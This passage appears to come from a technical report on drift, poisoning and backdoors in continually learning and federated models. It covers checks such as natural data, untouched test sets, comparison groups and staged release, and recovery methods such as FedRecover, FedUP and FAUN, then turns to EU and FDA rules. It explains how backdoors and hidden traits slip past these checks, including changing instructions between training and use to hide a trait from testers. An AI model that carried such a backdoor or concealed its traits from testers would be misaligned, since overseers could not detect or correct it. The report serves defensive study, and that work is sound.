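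This is consistent with the calculation, which guarantees only that a small step won't go the wrong way, not that it will move the model far enough to change its output.

The background instructions also had to be the same in training and in use. With Qwen's standard instructions in both, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, compared with 12.9% when it had no instructions in use. When Nief and colleagues trained the model with instructions identifying it as ChatGPT, it named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers under those instructions and in about 1% under Qwen's own. Changing the instructions between training and use might therefore be an easy way to suppress such traits, but it could also hide them from a tester who doesn't use the training instructions.

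Nief and colleagues call the effect an unstable way to transmit behaviour, which makes accidental transmission less of a worry. But the conditions for the effect are common in fleets of language models. LoRA is a standard way to adapt a model on a device with little memory, and a company is likely to give every copy of its assistant the same background instructions. It is unclear whether the LoRA finding explains the original GPT-4o results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

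## Keeping a reference outside the loop and undoing damage

Screening fails when a bad contribution looks like an ordinary one. Some measures protect the central model without requiring the server to judge contributions. They compare the model with something the loop can't change, or limit how far and how fast it can go wrong. The table shows the effect of each measure when used alone.

| Measure | Honest error | Feedback-induced drift | Sabotage | Backdoor |
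|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of natural data | Limits it | Limits it if the model didn't influence the data | Limits some kinds | Little effect |
| Untouched test set | Reveals it | Can't tell it from a change in the world | Reveals it | Misses it |
| Comparison group | Reveals new errors only | Reveals it | Reveals it if it is recent | Usually misses it |
| Limit on change per round | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it | Little effect |
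| Staged release | Reveals sudden errors | Usually misses it | Reveals it if sudden | Usually misses it |

### Natural data and untouched tests

In the earlier error calculation, the central model's error settles at a level that depends on a, the share of the data that devices label. A company therefore has to keep the share of natural data constant, rather than the amount. Suppose it keeps a million natural samples and adds a million that devices have labelled. Then a is 0.5, and the error settles at b, the bias that devices add in one round. If the device-labelled samples grow to 9 million, a rises to 0.9 and the error settles at 9b, even though the company still has all its natural data.

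Natural data limits drift only if the model didn't influence it. In the keyboard example, people use a phrase once per 100 messages without suggestions, but the central estimate settles at 5. If a share h of the training data comes from phones with suggestions turned off, the estimate settles at:

1 / (1 − 0.8(1 − h))

That is about 3.6 when h is a tenth and 1.7 when it is half. Messages written before the keyboard's release would also be free of its influence, but they wouldn't contain new words.

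Natural data helps against poisoning when honest users contradict the attacker, as with the café's closing time. It does little against a backdoor, because clean data rarely contains the trigger.

A test set of natural examples, labelled by people and never used in training, reveals errors that would be marked correct by the devices' own labels, as well as sabotage that lowers accuracy. But it can miss a backdoor. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. The model got 97.8% of ordinary images right, the same as a model retrained without the attackers, yet it gave the attackers' answer for 99.8% of images containing the trigger.

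An old test set detects drift but can't show its cause. Suppose the model predicts a phrase five times per 100 messages, but the test messages contain it only once per 100. The model will score badly whether the feedback loop inflated its prediction or a hit song made the phrase popular after the test messages were collected. If the song is the cause, the model is right and the test set is out of date.

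A test set can also become part of the loop without anyone training on it, if engineers use it to choose which version to release. Suppose they test 100 equally good versions on 10,000 sentences and release the one with the highest score. If each version's true accuracy is 80% and the versions make independent mistakes, the released version's score will be about one percentage point too high. A second test set, used only rarely, would give a fairer estimate.

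### A comparison group

A company can separate drift from changes in the world by picking phones at random and leaving them on the old model, or turning their suggestions off. A change in the world, such as a hit song, reaches both these phones and the rest, so a lasting difference between the two groups suggests that the model is the cause. The phones have to be picked at random because people who turn suggestions off themselves may write differently anyway.

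A comparison group that keeps the old model shows how much the suggestions' influence has grown since that model, while a group without suggestions shows their full influence. Suppose the old model's estimate for the phrase was 1 use per 100 messages and the current model's is 5. People with the current model use the phrase five times per 100 messages, people with the old model 1.8 times, and people without suggestions once.

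Small effects take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 use per 100 messages to 1.1, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly 160,000 messages. That is 160 messages from each of 1,000 phones, and more in practice because one person's messages resemble each other. People in the comparison group also receive messages from people outside it and may copy the phrase, which makes the model's influence look smaller than it is.

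A comparison group won't reveal errors that the old and new models share, and it will reveal a backdoor only if the trigger comes up and someone notices the result. People in the group also miss improvements, which may be acceptable for a keyboard but not for a car whose update fixes a safety fault. The group's models must also stay frozen. If they keep adapting to their own labels while sending samples to the server, they can become the kind of closed group that makes a whole network collapse.

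### Limits on change and staged release

A server can limit how far the central model moves in one round. If the keyboard's estimate can rise by at most 0.1 per round, it takes 45 rounds instead of 11 to reach 4.5, and it still ends up at 5. The limit gives people more time to notice the drift, but it slows useful corrections just as much.

Limiting how far the central model can move from a fixed reference model, rather than from the previous round's model, would stop drift at a set distance. It would also stop useful learning at that distance until someone approved a new reference.

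A backdoor can fit within either limit. By the earlier calculation, making a model refuse a question 95% of the time instead of 1% takes a change of about 4.2 nats on the affected questions. If one question in 100,000 is affected, the average change over all questions is about 0.00004 nats.

In a staged release, a company sends the new model to perhaps 1% of devices, then 10%, then the rest, and stops if something goes wrong. This catches sudden, visible failures well and reduces the number of devices that return data from a faulty model. Drift usually builds up too slowly to appear in a one-week trial, and a trial can't reveal a problem the company doesn't measure. For example, users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release rated it well.

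A backdoor may even activate during the trial without anyone noticing. Suppose 10,000 people try a keyboard model for a week and each write 50 sentences a day. If one sentence in 100,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor activates about 35 times. Each time, one person sees one odd suggestion and has little reason to report it.

### Why restoring an old model isn't enough

When a check reveals a problem, the obvious response is to roll back to an earlier model, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. That update ran only on OpenAI's own servers, whereas a faulty model in a fleet of devices will also have affected the stored data and the phones.

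Suppose devices label 90% of the training data, their models add a bias of b to the error they inherit from the central model, and the central model's error has settled at 9b. The server restores an error-free model, then resumes training on samples it has already collected. The device models labelled those samples when they had inherited the error of 9b, so the labels carry an error of 10b. After one round, the central model's error is back at 0.9 × 10b = 9b.

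Deleting the stored samples doesn't help if the phones still run the old model, because they give new samples the same faulty labels. The company has to replace the device models too:

| What the company cleans up | Error after one round |
|---|---|
| Central model only | 9b |
| Central model and stored samples | 9b |
| Central model, stored samples and 80% of devices | 2.5b |
| Central model, stored samples and all devices | 0.9b |

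In the third row, the fifth of the fleet that missed the update still produces labels with an error of 10b, and these labels account for most of the remaining error. A server could reject returns from outdated models, but it would then learn nothing from people who rarely update their phones.

Even after a complete clean-up, the error climbs back toward 9b unless the company also adds natural data or reduces the devices' bias.

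To delete the right samples, the company needs a record of which model version labelled each one and whether a person checked the label. It has to start keeping that record before anything goes wrong.

The server also has to know how far back to go, because going too far discards useful learning and not going far enough leaves poisoned updates in the model. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, point out that a server often can't tell in which round an attack began. Detection methods need many updates before they can identify an attacker with confidence, and by then the central model may have been incorporating poisoned updates for a long time.

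### Rebuilding a model without the attackers

If the server knows which devices were malicious, it can undo the damage by retraining from the beginning without them, but every honest device then has to repeat its share of the training. FedRecover moves most of that work to the server, which stores the central model and every device's update from each round. Once the server has a list of attackers, it goes back to the starting model and replays the training without them.

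The server can't simply reuse the stored updates. Each device computed its update from a poisoned central model, and the replayed model has different weights. When Cao and colleagues reused the updates unchanged, the resulting models did little better than random guessing. FedRecover therefore corrects each one:

estimated update = stored update + H × (new weights − old weights)

The matrix H describes how a device's update changes when the central model's weights change. The server approximates it from rounds in which the honest devices compute fresh updates: the first 20, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests a fresh update from a device whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires about 220 fresh updates per device, or 11% of the work of full retraining.

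In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 devices planted a backdoor that worked every time, even though the server used the trimmed mean. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1% and produced models that misclassified 7% of ordinary images. FedRecover saved the devices 88% of the work on average. Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered model stays within a fixed distance of the retrained one, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

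The main drawback of logging every update is the storage it requires. Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 terabytes for a million devices that each take part in 100 rounds of training a small image model, or about one megabyte per update. An update for a 10-million-weight keyboard model takes about 40 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so logging the same number of updates would take around 4,000 terabytes.

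Newer methods from federated unlearning, which removes a participant's influence from a trained model without starting again, need much less history. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) stores only the weights that devices sent in the last round before recovery. The server finds the large weights that differ most between honest and malicious devices and sets them to zero, then the honest devices continue training. It removes about 10% of the weights in the layers it selects when data is spread evenly across devices, and about 5% when it is uneven, because uneven data makes it easier to remove useful weights by mistake.

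In tests with 5 to 20 devices, FedUP recovered in one to four rounds, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining. In one test, four of ten devices had planted a backdoor in a classifier of small photographs. FedUP reduced the backdoor's success rate from 89% to 2%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

However, the method compares honest and malicious updates from the last round, so it works only if the attackers took part in that round. This is easy to arrange with ten devices, but in a large fleet with few attackers, most rounds include none. Attackers might also trigger recovery repeatedly to disrupt training, so Romandini and colleagues limit how often recovery can run.

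Zhao and colleagues propose FAUN, a method that stores a small clean dataset and the attackers' updates from the last ten rounds. The server averages each attacker's recent updates, then adjusts the result to make it as harmful as possible on the clean data. This is meant to find the direction in which the attackers were pushing the model, so that the server can move it the other way. After ten rounds of this, the honest devices train the model normally for another 40.

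The published formulas don't match that description. As printed, they move the model toward the point where its loss is highest, so anyone reproducing the method should first check the signs.

The main test used handwritten digits and 20 devices, six of them malicious:

| Method | Accuracy after sabotage | Backdoor success | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
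| No recovery | 70.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744–790 |
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |

FedRecover took longer than retraining here. The earlier saving of 88% is consistent with this because it counted only the devices' work, not the server's. On small photographs, FAUN raised the sabotaged model's accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2%, close to the 84.5% that retraining achieved.

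Recovery has received much less attention than prevention. In their classification of defences, Khan and colleagues found only one method that works after training, FedRecover. The tests of all three methods used small classifiers, so they don't show how well a company could remove a planted refusal from a large language model.

All three methods also need a list of attackers, so they depend on the screening that a backdoor may have evaded. If the screening wrongly flagged speakers of a dialect as attackers, recovery removes what the central model learned from them.

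Removing the attackers may not remove the poison either. In the café example, honest devices ended up sending about eight in nine of the false closing times. A server that rebuilt its model without the attackers would still train on the false times from honest devices.

### Update logs and privacy

Selective recovery requires the server to know what each device sent. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't log them. A company that promises its users this protection therefore can't use FedRecover, FedUP or FAUN as published.

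Without secure aggregation, keeping a log of updates creates a privacy risk. Romandini and colleagues warn that someone who breaks into the server could reconstruct private data from the stored updates. A break-in could expose years of updates if the server keeps them all, but little if it deletes each one after use. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this extra risk when the break-in comes after training. They also suggest using FedRecover to make a model forget honest users who leave, but that would require the server to keep a detailed record of everyone who stays.

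Keeping only the central model from each round avoids most of this problem. For a model with 10 million weights, that takes about 40 megabytes per round. The company can then roll back to an earlier round, but it can't remove just one device's influence. It could also store totals for fixed groups of 100 phones. If one phone turned out to be malicious, the server could retrain without that phone's group, but it would also lose the contributions of the other 99.

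### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to deal with these loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or minimise it where they can't remove it, and must address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't set a minimum share of natural data or require a comparison group.

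The same article requires high-risk systems to resist attacks. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components, not for false updates from devices, but such updates should still fall under the article's broader requirement to resist outsiders who try to change how a system behaves.

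High-risk systems include certain uses of biometric identification and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A phone keyboard or a shopping app's recommendations would not normally count as high-risk, so the duty doesn't apply to most of the deployed loops described earlier.

It also doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national oversight were running late. Under the final text, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

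Systems already on the market by then are covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a change in design. If it doesn't, a system could keep learning from data shaped by its own outputs for years without being subject to the duty.

In the United States, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses planned changes to AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan with the device, which should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and what effects they may have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without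 a new application for each one (law firm Ballard Spahr, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*).
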